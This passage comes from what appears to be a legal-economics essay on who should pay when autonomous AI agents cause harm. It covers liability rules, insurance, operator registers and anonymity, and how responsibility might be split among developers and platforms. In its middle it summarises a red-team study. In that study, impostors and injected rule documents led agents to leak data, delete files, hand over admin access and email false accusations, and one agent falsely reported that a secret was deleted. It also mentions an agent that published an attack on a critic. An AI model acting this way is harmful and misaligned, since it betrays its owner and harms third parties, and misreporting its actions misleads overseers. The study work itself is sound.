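An operator with 17,000 would therefore take care under negligence but not under strict liability. Shavell found the same pattern in general and concluded that the judgment-proof problem is less severe under negligence. This result depends on his model's treatment of care as effort, such as the time an operator spends reading an agent's posts. If care costs money instead, strict liability can produce more care than negligence, according to *On the Judgment Proof Problem*.

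Negligence also loses its advantage if carelessness is hard to prove. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that AI's complexity can obscure the facts so much that a claimant loses even when the defendant probably made a mistake. In the example, strict liability gives the stronger incentive if claimants who find the operator can prove carelessness less than three-quarters of the time.

The two rules also affect the number of agents people release. Suppose an operator spends 600 a year on care, and the agent still causes expected harm of 500. Under strict liability the operator pays for both, so running the agent costs 1,100 a year. Under negligence a careful operator pays only the 600, and victims bear the harm. Someone who values the agent at 900 a year would therefore run it under negligence but not under strict liability, although its total cost exceeds its value. *Strict Liability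 versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) introduced this distinction between how carefully people do something and how much they do it.

The number of agents an operator runs matters because agents are easy to copy. Ten copies with the same faulty instructions could each cause 50,000 in harm in the same week, for a total of 500,000. An operator with 50,000 can pay for one agent's mistake but is judgment-proof if all ten cause harm, and neither rule then gives them enough reason to limit the number of agents they run.

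*The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) argues that American courts should stop limiting strict liability to activities that few people engage in. The example suggests why, since each careful operator causes 500 in uncompensated harm and the total grows as agents become more common.

There is a good argument against strict liability when an agent mostly benefits people other than its operator. An operator whose agent fixes bugs in free software receives little of the benefit but would pay for all of the harm. Strict liability could lead that operator to stop running the agent even if it did more good than harm.

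Supervision is harder to influence through a negligence rule because courts can't see most of it. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives the example of how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. A court can't include this in the standard of care, so a negligence rule gives the driver too little reason to do it. Under strict liability, the driver benefits from anything that prevents an accident. Similarly, a court can see whether an operator required approval for each post, but not whether they read the posts before clicking "approve". Under a negligence rule, operators will therefore tend to choose good settings but give little attention to supervision.

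A log would help show what the operator did, but negligence law gives careless operators a reason not to keep one, because the claimant normally has to prove carelessness. Judges often decide whether a precaution was reasonable with the Hand formula, which compares the burden of taking it with the expected harm it would prevent. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that an AI system's own risk assessments can supply the figures for this comparison. An agent's log might also show that the agent warned of a serious risk and the operator ignored the warning. Courts can penalise people who destroy evidence when a lawsuit is coming, but it is harder to penalise someone who never switched logging on.

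Under strict liability, the operator is liable whether or not the log shows they were at fault, and an operator who pays for every accident has reason to keep a log to find out what went wrong. But the log could still prove that the agent was theirs, so an operator who hopes to avoid being identified would not keep one under either strict liability or a fault-based rule.

*Acting with AI* argues that fault-based liability works best where courts can reconstruct the exchange between the person and the AI, and that strict liability serves victims better where that evidence is missing. Legislators could give careful operators a good reason to keep a complete log by making operators strictly liable unless they can produce one.

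### What an operator can control

Liability can only lead operators to take precautions that are available to them. The best evidence on which precautions are available comes from *Agents of Chaos*, by Natalie Shapira and colleagues. In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents misbehave. All six ran on OpenClaw. Four used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

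Each agent had its own virtual machine and could use email and Discord. The agents could run commands without restriction and edit their own instructions. An agent's "owner" set it up and controlled it, and everyone else was a "non-owner", with no authority over it. The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches, many of which began with an ordinary conversation between an agent and a non-owner:

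- One agent gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with that person. Another refused to reveal a social security number from an email, then disclosed it when asked for the whole message.
- A non-owner who posed as the owner in a new private chat got an agent to delete its files and hand over administrative access.
- An agent adopted a set of rules that a non-owner could still edit. It later followed new rules in the document, removing people from a chat server and trying to get other agents to shut down.
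- After a non-owner asked two agents to respond to each other's messages, they continued for at least nine days.
- An agent emailed its contacts a false accusation against an invented person, at the request of someone impersonating its owner.

The agents also resisted some attacks. One refused to forge an email's sender address, no matter how the request was presented, and another refused to pass on malicious instructions to other agents.

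Tighter permissions could have prevented much of the damage. An agent that can't delete its own files or change who administers it won't do so for an impostor. Requiring approval for mass emails would probably have stopped the false accusation, and a time limit would have cut short the nine-day conversation. The paper itself suggests putting the owner's permanent Discord ID in the agent's instructions, so that an impostor can't pass as the owner by copying their name. It warns that this would be harder to do across several services.

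Supervision would have helped with the slower failures. An owner who checked the activity logs daily would have noticed the endless conversation long before the ninth day. Daily checks would do less to stop an email that goes out within minutes.

Other failures were largely beyond the owner's control. The models receive instructions and information in the same stream of text, so they can't reliably distinguish their owner's orders from orders inside a document they are reading. The paper describes this as a structural feature of current agents, not a fixable bug. Owners can limit what a deceived agent can do, but they can't prevent every deception.

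The agents' reports were also unreliable, which makes supervision harder. One agent disabled its email program to protect a non-owner's secret and reported that the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the message in the online mailbox. A careful operator therefore has to check the systems the agent acts on, which takes more time.

The study tested whether such failures could happen, not how often, so it can't provide the percentages for the economic model. The owners had also given the agents unusually broad permissions, and the software was new and had many faults. The study is good evidence that settings matter, but it doesn't show how much risk remains with the best settings.

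Some precautions also make an agent less useful. An assistant that needs approval for every email saves its owner little time, and this loss is part of the burden of taking care, along with any money spent. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed 21 papers and open-source systems and then examined five commercial agents. It found that the commercial agents tended to offer only one alternative to constant permission requests, which was to let an AI safeguard decide, and users could not always control that safeguard. Better software would make precautions less burdensome, which might improve safety as much as heavier damages would.

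An operator has least control over what happens when an agent meets other people's agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes between agents governed by one organisation, agents that share a platform under agreed rules, and agents on the open internet. With each successive setting, more of the necessary controls are outside the operator's reach. The operator can still restrict what the agent does on the open internet, or keep it off entirely.

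Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) proposes that liability should depend on who controls the agent. It sorts agents into five levels of autonomy. The user is mostly liable at the lowest two levels, and responsibility shifts towards developers at the higher ones. Its model is British law on self-driving cars, which protects the person in the car from liability for how the car drives itself.

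Reducing an operator's liability as the bot's autonomy rises is fair to someone who buys a finished product with few settings. It works badly for software like OpenClaw, where the operator decides how much autonomy to allow and could reduce their own liability by switching off the approval step. It makes more sense to judge these operators on how much autonomy they chose to allow. Developers should bear some liability too because, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out, any party that bears none of the loss will invest too little in preventing it.

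### Evidence from operators and other risky activities

There seems to be no study yet of whether the threat of liability changes how people configure agents. The nearest research is on how people decide what to let an agent do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that permission decisions depended on the request's scope and risk, the task, and the environment. How closely people watched an agent depended on how risky the task felt and how much they trusted the agent, but also on how much time they had and how tired they were.

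These findings suggest that operators respond to risk. The practitioners also cared about whether an action matched what they wanted and whether they could undo it, which are mainly concerns about their own work. Fatigue is hard to fit into the economic model, since higher damages don't make a tired operator more attentive.

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) asked 205 users about invented scenarios in which an agent might access or share data, and used their answers to design a system that predicts users' decisions. People may decide differently when a real agent interrupts them repeatedly, and the study did not vary who would be liable for a mistake.

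Better evidence on liability comes from activities where the law changed and researchers could count the accidents. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) compared American states between 1970 and 1998. Some had adopted no-fault laws, which limit drivers' liability for the accidents they cause, and Cohen and Dehejia found that these laws led to more deaths. This supports the prediction that people take less care when they pay less for the harm they cause.

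Small oil producers in Texas illustrated the judgment-proof problem: they could cause pollution and then go bankrupt, leaving others to pay for the clean-up. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Judson Boomhower (2019) studied what happened when the state made producers put up financial guarantees. Some small producers left the industry, and environmental outcomes improved. Evidently, liability alone had not sufficiently deterred firms with little to lose.

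Publicizing data breaches seems to have had a modest effect. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, found that laws requiring companies to tell people about breaches reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6 percent. These laws don't make companies liable for the loss, but disclosure helps victims and customers find out whom to blame.

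All of these groups are easier to trace than an anonymous hobbyist. Cars have number plates, oil producers need permits, and companies that lose data usually have a name and an address. The studies therefore support the parts of the model about money and care, but provide little evidence about people whom victims can't find.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance enables a judgment-proof operator to pay damages. Suppose the operator with 10,000 must buy cover for the full 50,000, and that victims always find the operator. A fair premium would be 2,000 a year without care and 500 with it. If the insurer can check the operator's precautions, spending 600 on care reduces the premium by 1,500, so the operator takes care where it otherwise would not.

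If the insurer can't check how carefully an operator configures a bot, it charges the same premium whether or not the operator takes care, and it pays for any harm, so the operator gains nothing from being careful. Shavell concluded that compulsory insurance could then make people less careful than they would be if they were uninsured and risked losing what they owned. Cohen and Dehejia found signs of this among drivers, since insuring more of them led to more traffic deaths.

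*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, by Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011), found that private insurance reduced leaks from underground fuel tanks where insurers could judge the risk. Tank owners must be able to pay for leaks. One American state replaced its public fund with private insurance, which charged more for tanks likely to leak. This gave owners a reason to replace old tanks before they failed, and the number of leaks fell by more than 20 percent.

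Agents fall somewhere between tanks and drivers. An insurer could automatically check the model, the permissions and the approval rules, perhaps every day, but could not easily check how attentively the operator reads what the agent writes. An agent that can edit its own instructions may also soon differ from the one the insurer approved, so insurers would probably want to prohibit or monitor such editing.

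Insurance gives operators much less reason to take care when victims can't identify them. If victims find the operator only 30 percent of the time, the insurer pays fewer claims, and the fair premiums fall to 600 without care and 150 with it. Care then saves the operator 450 in premiums, which is less than it costs. With insurance, the poor operator faces the same 40 percent threshold as the rich one.

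Another objection is that care and insurance together would cost the operator 1,100 a year, which is a lot for a student with a useful hobby project. Shavell warns that compulsory insurance can exclude people whose activity does more good than harm, and suggests that the best requirement may be less than full cover. The alternative is to require a minimum level of assets, which doesn't weaken the incentive to take care. But it would exclude a careful student with no savings, even if the agent's expected harm was only 500 a year.

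Interface recommends a system like the British one for self-driving cars, in which the insurer compensates the victim quickly and then recovers the money from whoever was responsible. As with registration, a platform or another gatekeeper would have to enforce the insurance requirement by asking for proof of cover before letting an agent in.

### Safe harbours for named settings

A safe harbour would protect operators from some or all liability if they used settings that the law specified in advance. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, calls immunity the "carrot", offered in return for measures such as outside audits and public disclosure. Few hobbyists could pay for an audit, but they could follow a short list of settings. The list might require approval before the agent contacts strangers, instructions that the agent can't edit, a spending limit, and a log that the operator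 keeps for six months.

Data security law has a precedent. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised standard. The business has to show that its programme conformed, which gives it a reason to keep records.

The main attraction of a published list of safeguards is that operators would know what counts as reasonable care. The lawyers who advised Singapore's regulator on agents could not say how many safeguards are enough, so a hobbyist has little chance of working it out. Makers of agent software could also use the list to turn on the right settings by default, which would be much easier for operators than designing safeguards themselves.

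However, operators would have little reason to do anything that wasn't on the list. They might, for instance, approve every message without reading it. A weaker safe harbour could reduce this problem by treating the listed settings as evidence of reasonable care. A victim could rebut that evidence by showing that the operator had ignored obvious signs of trouble, so operators would be less certain of protection.

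The list would also go out of date. Shavell notes that safety regulation is only as good as the regulator's ability to design it, and agent software changes quickly. An update fixed some of OpenClaw's scheduling faults while the testing for *Agents of Chaos* was still under way. Each version could expire after a year, but a regulator would then have to keep rewriting the list.

Victims would bear the harm that the approved settings failed to prevent. In early 2025 OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on a dozen eggs without permission, although OpenAI had designed it to ask before making purchases. Haykel uses the case to show that harm can occur without gross carelessness, and discusses no-fault funds that would compensate victims quickly. But if every operator paid the same fee into such a fund, none would save money by being careful.

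A safe harbour would appeal most to companies and to people who work under their own names, many of whom already have reasons to be careful. It would offer little to operators who expect never to be found, because they already avoid liability without changing any settings.

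## Do such rules drive operators into anonymity or abroad?

An operator who fears having to pay for a bot's harm can make the bot safer, but can also hide or move out of a court's reach. The standard model of liability treats the chance of having to pay as fixed, although operators can often lower it.

Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, showed that fines should not necessarily be as high as possible when offenders can spend money to reduce their chance of being caught and fined. A larger fine gives them more reason to spend money on hiding, which is a waste for society. Economists in Becker's tradition had argued for the highest possible fines because a rare but very large fine can deter as well as a common small one and costs the government less to enforce.

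### When hiding is cheaper than care

Suppose again that an agent has a 4 percent chance each year of causing harm, and that $600 of care would cut this to 1 percent. Victims have a 50 percent chance of making the operator pay. The operator can cut that chance to 10 percent by spending $700 a year to hide their identity. The table shows what each choice costs the operator in an average year, assuming they can afford the sanction.

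| Choice | Sanction of $50,000 | Sanction of $150,000 | Sanction of $150,000, with better tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $1,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Care | $850 | $1,350 | $1,350 |
| Concealment | $900 | $1,300 | $1,900 |
| Both | $1,350 | $1,450 | $1,600 |

With a $50,000 sanction, care is the cheapest option for the operator. Tripling the sanction makes concealment cheapest, which leaves the public worse off because the chance of harm goes back up to 4 percent and victims are less likely to get any money. In the last column, concealment still leaves a 20 percent chance of having to pay, and care is cheapest again.

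With the original tracing, the operator switches from care to concealment when the sanction passes $100,000. Above $200,000, doing both is cheapest, which makes the agent safer again but leaves nine out of ten victims unpaid. Heavier penalties therefore backfire only over a certain range. Better tracing is more dependable. If victims could find at least one in eight hidden operators, concealment alone would never be cheaper than care in this example, however large the sanction. Making concealment more expensive also helps. With a $150,000 sanction, an extra $51 a year would be enough to make the operator choose care again.

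The example assumes that hiding takes some effort. MJ Rathbun's operator needed little effort, since GitHub asked only for an email address. If anonymity is free, hiding costs the operator $200 a year at the lower sanction, compared with $850 for taking care, and no increase in the sanction makes taking care without hiding the cheaper choice. Liability doesn't drive such operators into anonymity, because they are already anonymous. Several older registers offer evidence on whether an identity rule can make it expensive for them to stay anonymous.

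### South Korea's real-name rule

In July 2007 South Korea began requiring large websites to verify people's identities before letting them post. Users could still appear under a nickname, so the rule resembled the pseudonymous registers that people now propose for agents.

According to the Constitutional Court of Korea's *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2 etc* (2023), a translation of an August 2012 decision, the rule covered 35 websites in 2007 and 153 in 2009, after the government extended it to any site with at least 100,000 daily users. Sites had to keep the identity data until six months after a post came down, or indefinitely if the post was never removed. A site that defied an order to comply could be fined up to 30 million won.

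In *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, Cho and Kim compared two political forums before and after the rule took effect. On a popular portal where people used nicknames, the share of posts with common swear words fell from 5.16 to 3.71 percent in the first 60 days, whereas it had risen over the same months a year earlier. On a newspaper's forum that already displayed real names, the share barely changed. The rule did not clearly reduce the number of people taking part.

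These results suggest that people are more polite when someone can trace them, but the effect on individuals is less clear. Among people who had sworn before the rule, those who posted only once were less likely to swear again, while the heaviest posters became more likely to. Some of the overall improvement may therefore have come from a change in who was posting. Most large Korean sites had also checked identities at sign-up before 2007, so the law may have done more to make existing members aware that they were traceable than to make them easier to trace.

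Other figures are less encouraging. According to an article quoted in Global Voices' *South Korea* (2012), the communications regulator found that malicious comments fell from 13.9 percent of forum messages in 2007 to 13.0 percent a year later. The court saw no evidence in the regulator's research that defamatory or insulting posts had fallen significantly. Counting swear words can't show whether defamation fell, because defamatory posts can be polite.

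The court struck the rule down unanimously, partly because it caused users "to escape to overseas websites" and put Korean sites at a disadvantage. *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online* (Lee, 2012) reported that critics and pundits had moved to foreign services such as Google and Twitter. In 2009 Google had switched off uploads and comments on the Korean version of YouTube instead of checking names. The rule probably sped up the move abroad, but it is hard to know by how much, because the court gave no count of the users who left and foreign social networks were also growing quickly in countries without such a rule.

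The stored identities also attracted hackers. In 2011 they stole the personal data of about 35 million people, more than half of South Korea's population, from the company that ran the social network Cyworld. Critics were only partly right to blame the real-name rule. It gave Korean sites another reason to keep the data, but many had collected national identity numbers before the law required any checks. A registry of agent operators would attract hackers too.

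### SIM cards in someone else's name

Many governments require people to show identification to buy a SIM card, so that police can trace a phone number to a person. *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIM cards* (2016), by the mobile industry's trade body, GSMA, stated that there was no empirical evidence that this directly reduces crime. GSMA's members have to pay for the checks, which gives it a reason to be sceptical, and the lack of evidence may partly mean that few governments have looked for any. But Mexico reviewed its register, introduced in 2009, and repealed it three years later after finding that it had not helped to prevent, investigate or prosecute the crimes it targeted, according to a GSMA report quoted in Statewatch's *UK history repeats itself with calls to introduce mandatory SIM registration*.

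Nigeria has gone further than most countries in SIM registration, linking every active SIM to a national identity number between December 2020 and September 2024. The Nigerian newspaper Leadership argues that this made it much easier to identify the people behind ransom calls. Police made little use of the register at first. Biometric Update's *Nigeria struggles to utilize biometric SIM registration to ID criminals* quoted someone who knew of only three kidnapping investigations that had used it successfully by January 2024. Criminals also adapted. In September 2026, police called pre-registered SIM cards, which are sold already registered under another name, a threat to national security, according to THISDAYLIVE's *Pre-registered SIM Cards Pose Threat to National Security, Police Assert* (2026).

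Fraudulent SIM registration occurs even in well-organised states. In August 2026, Singapore's police arrested 20 people and investigated 42 others over SIM cards registered for illicit purposes, after a two-and-a-half-week operation, according to AsiaOne's *20 people arrested, 42 under probe for fraudulently registering SIM cards* (2026). IANS's *Misuse of SIMs may attract up to 3 years' imprisonment* (2026) reports that a sales agent in India activated 25 SIM cards using citizens' documents without their knowledge.

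If registrants were automatically liable for bots registered in their names, the 25 people in the Indian case could owe damages for bots they had never heard of. They would need a defence of stolen identity, which dishonest operators could also try to use. Unless a registry checks identities well when people register, courts will have to check them during disputes.

SIM rules seem to make hiding more expensive. Buying phone verification for a fake account costs far more in Japan than in Britain. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo identification rules. The average price in Australia was $3.24, though, and a few dollars won't stop someone with a single agent.

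The same research shows that demand easily moves to accounts registered in other countries. Before national elections, the price of a fake account registered in the country holding the election rose by an average of 12 percent on Telegram and 15 percent on WhatsApp, where other users can see which country a phone number comes from. The researchers found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram, where a buyer can use an account registered anywhere. After Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, sellers stopped offering Russian verifications, but those based in Russia kept selling ones from other countries. A strict national rule therefore works best if the platform reveals where an account was registered or requires local registration.

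### False details and private domain names

Anyone who buys a website address must give contact details, which used to appear in a public directory called WHOIS. NORC at the University of Chicago checked 1,419 domain names for ICANN, which oversees the system, and estimated in its *Study of the Accuracy of WHOIS Registrant Contact Information* (2010) that only 23 percent of records were fully accurate. A record could fail even if the owner hadn't lied, because the owner had an unlisted phone number or didn't want to be interviewed. About another 23 percent of records met a slightly looser standard, and only 8 percent failed every test.

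Criminals were much harder to reach than other owners. Clayton and Mansfield, in *A Study of Whois Privacy and Proxy Service Abuse*, examined domains collected mainly in 2012 and tried to phone a sample of the people who had registered them. They used three groups of domains that people had registered for crime:

| Type of website | Used a privacy or proxy service | Impossible to reach by phone |
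|---|---|---|
| Unlicensed pharmacies | 54.8% | 91.8% |
| Advance fee fraud | 46.5% | 88.9% |
| Domains registered for phishing | 31.2% | 92.5% |
| Legal adult websites | 44.2% | 55.1% |
| Banks | 28.2% | 44.6% |
| Legal pharmacies | 8.8% | 24.2% |

A privacy or proxy service lists its own contact details in the directory instead of the owner's. The criminal groups used these services at quite different rates, but about nine in ten of each group were unreachable, because those who didn't use a service mostly gave useless details. Banning the services would therefore have exposed many lawful owners and few criminals. People who want to hide will usually switch methods if one becomes unavailable.

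The public directory became much less useful after the EU's data protection regulation took effect in 2018, mainly because the companies that sell domain names hid many customers' contact details. Interisle's *WHOIS Contact Data Availability and Registrant Classification Study* (2021) found that 57.3 percent of domains had redacted details, although only about 11.5 percent might belong to individuals whom the regulation protects. Redaction and privacy or proxy services together left 86.5 percent of owners unidentifiable through WHOIS.

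The DNS Research Federation's *Privacy/Proxy Services* reports that 88 percent of the registration data in a later sample of abusive domains was not directly available. Interisle's figure for domains in general is almost the same. Since nearly all owners are hidden, being hidden is no longer a sign of bad intentions. Investigators can still ask the company that sold the domain for the owner's details, but those may be false.

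### Drones that broadcast their number

American drone registration comes closest to a licence plate for a machine that anyone can buy. In December 2015 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began requiring hobbyists to register if they fly drones heavier than 250 grams. A federal appeals court struck the requirement down in May 2017, but Congress restored it that December. Nearly 300,000 owners registered in the first month of the 2015 rule, when the FAA was refunding the $5 fee. Many people will therefore comply with a cheap and simple rule, but the figure doesn't measure how many ignored it.

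Since September 2023, most registered drones have also had to use Remote ID, a radio signal that gives the drone's identifier, its position and the position of its controls or take-off point. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can pick up the signal, but only the FAA can match the identifier to a name, which it can share with police. The FAA delayed enforcement until March 2024 because some pilots couldn't get the equipment in time.

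Compliance is hard to measure because drones that send no signal don't appear in the signal data. The records are also of little use if nobody looks at them, as with the trader Navinder Sarao. In June 2024 the US Government Accountability Office found that police forces often knew little about Remote ID, and that the FAA had not finished a tool to give them quick access to registration data.

Manufacturers build the Remote ID signal into most new drones, so pilots comply unless they make an effort to hide. Agent software could similarly attach an identifier by default. That would probably work for operators who are careless but not trying to hide. Someone determined to remain anonymous could change free software like OpenClaw to remove the identifier, much as a hobbyist can build a drone without a transmitter.

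### Moving the firm, the server or only the apparent location

Operators who don't want to hide may try to leave instead. People use "moving abroad" to describe three quite different things:

| What moves | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The firm, or its legal registration | The country that licenses and supervises it | Rules in the places where it does business |
| The server | The country whose courts can most easily seize the machine or its records | The operator's own duties at home |
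| Only the apparent location | What a website can see | Where the person is, and usually the law that applies to them |

In 2015 New York began requiring a licence, known as the BitLicense, from companies that handled cryptocurrency for New Yorkers. At least ten companies, including the exchange Kraken, stopped serving New Yorkers that summer. The application fee was $5,000, but another exchange, Bitstamp, put the full cost of applying at about $100,000. Because the rule depended on where the customers were, the companies that left didn't have to move their offices, and moving to New Jersey would not have helped a company that wanted to keep its New York customers.

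Some companies stayed, and others applied later, including Coinbase, which got its licence in 2017. The case shows that an expensive rule can drive firms away, but a BitLicense required capital, security measures and record-keeping as well as identity checks. A cheap identifier should have a much smaller effect. Algorithmic traders, for instance, don't seem to have left markets because of identification rules alone.

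Shipowners can choose their regulator without moving anything. A Greek shipowner can register a ship in Liberia, which then has the main responsibility for inspecting it, even if the ship never goes there. More than 70 percent of the world's merchant fleet by tonnage is registered outside the owner's country, and Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands together have more than 40 percent. If a registry for agents offered limited liability in return for few checks, as some registries for companies and ships do, operators would have an obvious reason to choose it.

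Countries responded by inspecting foreign ships in their own ports. An international convention on oil pollution also requires them to ensure that large tankers calling there are insured, whatever flag they fly. This makes the choice of flag much less important. But the system works only if ships need to visit ports that check, and some tankers carrying sanctioned oil sail under false flags and avoid those ports.

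In the third row, people stayed where they were. When Britain began requiring age checks for pornography in July 2025, many people turned to VPNs, which can make a user in London appear to be in another country. The communications regulator, Ofcom, reported that daily VPN users rose from about 650,000 to more than 1.4 million by mid-August, then fell to around 900,000 by November. Some users probably lost interest or completed the checks, but the daily total was still well over 200,000 above its earlier level.

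These people weren't trying to avoid liability, and many were adults who didn't want to show identification to a pornography site. But the figures show how quickly people will change their apparent location when it is cheap and they would otherwise have to identify themselves. An amateur who runs an agent is much more likely to do this, or to rent a server abroad, than to emigrate. Neither step physically moves the operator out of a court's reach, but both can make the operator harder to identify.

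### Rules that follow the victim

The simplest answer to relocation is to apply the law of the place where the harm happens. The EU's data protection and AI rules already cover many companies outside the EU. Someone defamed online by a person in another EU country can usually sue at home for all of the harm.

American courts are more cautious. In *Walden v. Fiore* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a defendant must have created some connection with the state where the claimant sues, and that it is not enough for the claimant to live there. This rule is harder to apply when an agent is involved. Suppose an operator in Ohio tells an agent to fix software, and the agent chooses to attack a volunteer in Oregon. A court in Oregon would have to decide whether the agent's choice counts as the operator's. The volunteer could still sue in Ohio, though that would be inconvenient. If the operator lived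 abroad, the volunteer might not have even that option.

Winning a judgment against someone abroad may also achieve little. Since 2010, American courts can enforce a foreign defamation judgment only if the foreign law protects speech as well as American law does, or if the defendant would have lost in an American court anyway. Regulators have similar trouble. Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 for ignoring its requests for information. 4chan, which had already sued Ofcom in the US, refused to pay.

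Some laws therefore require foreign companies to name a local representative. The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would require foreign AI developers to do this before offering their systems in the US. The representative would have to be a permanent resident, and the Attorney General would keep a public list of representatives. If a developer failed to name one, the Attorney General could ask a court to stop it from deploying its systems in the country.

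A victim could deliver legal papers to the representative, which would remove a common obstacle to suing a foreign company. But the representative would not have to pay the damages. The duty also falls on developers, not operators, so a hobbyist in another country whose agent posts on an American website would probably not have to name a representative. Losing access to the American market would also matter little to a volunteer who gives a model away.

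The bill also provides that if a developer is outside the court's jurisdiction, insolvent or otherwise unable to answer for the harm, the deployer can be liable to the same extent as the developer would have been. People who use an AI for personal purposes count as deployers, so an American hobbyist could have to pay for a defect in a foreign open-weight model. The hobbyist could then claim the money back from the developer, but that right is worth little if the developer is outside the court's jurisdiction.

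This would encourage visible operators to choose developers who can be sued in the US. It would also increase what an operator stands to lose by being found, without making anyone easier to find. In the earlier example, that change can lead an operator to hide instead of taking care.

Requiring a local representative whom victims can sue can also give a government a way to censor, because the police can arrest the representative. In July 2021 Russia passed a law requiring large foreign internet companies to open offices in the country. That September, Apple and Google removed an app that the opposition leader Alexei Navalny's team had made to coordinate votes against the ruling party, after the authorities threatened to prosecute the companies' employees in Russia.

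Gatekeepers avoid some of these problems because they can turn away a bot that has no identifier no matter where its operator is, as a port can turn away an uninsured ship. But they still have to recognise the bot. The Cambridge researchers suggest labelling accounts with their country of origin, as X has done, but note that many of the sellers they studied already offer ways around such labels. If only a few platforms require identifiers, operators can move to the others, as Korean commenters did.

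### The case for anonymous bots

The Korean court defended online anonymity because people without social or political power can criticise the majority or the government more freely if nobody knows who they are. People often don't know exactly what the law prohibits, so many of those who must identify themselves will say nothing, to be safe. In the court's view, the rule treated all citizens as potential wrongdoers because a few abused the internet. Foreigners and overseas Koreans often could not post, because the usual identity check required a resident registration number.

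Bot operators may trust the government that creates a register of them and still have good reason to fear that a later government will misuse it or that someone will steal it. Navalny's team had a Telegram bot that told voters which candidate to support, and Telegram suspended it during Russia's 2021 parliamentary election. A Russian court had banned his organisation as extremist that June, so a searchable register of operators would have given the authorities a list of people to arrest. Privacy International's *Timeline of SIM Card Registration Laws* warns that SIM registers already make it easier for governments to track vulnerable groups, and reports a leak of 1.3 billion Indonesian registration records.

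A whistleblower might use a bot to publish safety records that an employer keeps from the public. The employer could punish the whistleblower long before a court decided whether the publication was lawful, so a right to sue for retaliation is a poor substitute for anonymity. But anonymity also protects someone who uses a bot to publish invented records, and the people accused in those records need some way to find the operator.

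Researchers sometimes need undeclared bots because a platform that knows about a test can treat the test accounts differently. The study that found eight platforms failing to flag a bot had to use an unlabelled one. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics wanted to use fictitious profiles to test job websites for discrimination, but feared prosecution for breaking the sites' terms. A federal court held that doing so would not violate the main US hacking law. Unlike dissidents, researchers can usually identify themselves to a university or an ethics board without revealing themselves to the platform. The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit shows that such a board may not protect the people being tested, although they were able to complain to it.

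The court also argued that South Korea didn't need its rule, since police could already trace most offenders through network addresses and sites could remove harmful posts. This argument is less convincing for agents, because a network address may lead only to a rented server, and an agent can publish again elsewhere after a site deletes its post. In 2022, however, the court voted five to four to uphold a similar rule for message boards run by public bodies, as Choi reported in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*.

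A narrower rule could depend on what the bot does. An agent that spends money, submits code or messages thousands of strangers can cause harm that has little to do with its operator's opinions, so the case for keeping the operator's name on record is fairly strong. The case is much weaker for a bot that only posts in its own account, and labeling it as a bot may be enough. MJ Rathbun submitted code and also published a blog post. Under such a rule, its operator would have had to register because of the code, and Shambaugh could then have asked a court for the name because of the post.

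## Should developers, platforms and hosts share the responsibility?

If a court had identified MJ Rathbun's operator to Scott Shambaugh, the operator might have been a student with no savings. The companies whose models wrote the attack on Shambaugh could probably have paid damages, as could GitHub's owner, Microsoft. Allocation is how the law divides the cost of a harm among those who contributed to it. In 2025 and 2026, American politicians proposed several new ways to allocate the cost of harm by AI, most of which would make developers pay more.

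### What each party can do about the harm

The case for holding operators responsible is that they control the configuration, choose the task and get the benefit. The developer of a general-purpose model can't know whether a customer will use it to sort recipes or to write to strangers.

The RISE Act, a bill before the U.S. Senate, applies this reasoning to professionals such as doctors and lawyers. A developer would be immune from civil claims over errors its AI product made when a professional used it to serve a client, provided the developer had published the product's known limitations and kept that information up to date. The developer would lose this immunity if it acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct. This may be fair to a surgeon, who has training, a licence and usually insurance, but a hobbyist with an agent often has none of these.

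Developers can often prevent the same harm for much less money than operators can. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should place the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. Suppose 100,000 people each run an agent on one company's model, and the company could spend $1 million, or $10 per agent, to stop the model from exploiting security flaws it comes across. If each operator spent $600 a year on supervision, as in the earlier examples, the total would be $60 million a year.

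The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that the leading AI companies are often in the best position to bear primary responsibility, but that firms hosting or deploying models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. Giving the AI companies primary responsibility seems right for faults that every copy of a model has. The makers of MJ Rathbun's models could have done more to train them not to attack critics, but only the operator could have decided to read the posts before publication.

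Platforms and hosts usually know little about why someone released a bot, but they may be the only ones able to stop it when the operator doesn't respond. GitHub could delete a post, and a cloud company could switch off a rented machine. But in the US, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from most claims over what their users publish, so Shambaugh would probably have lost a defamation suit against GitHub.

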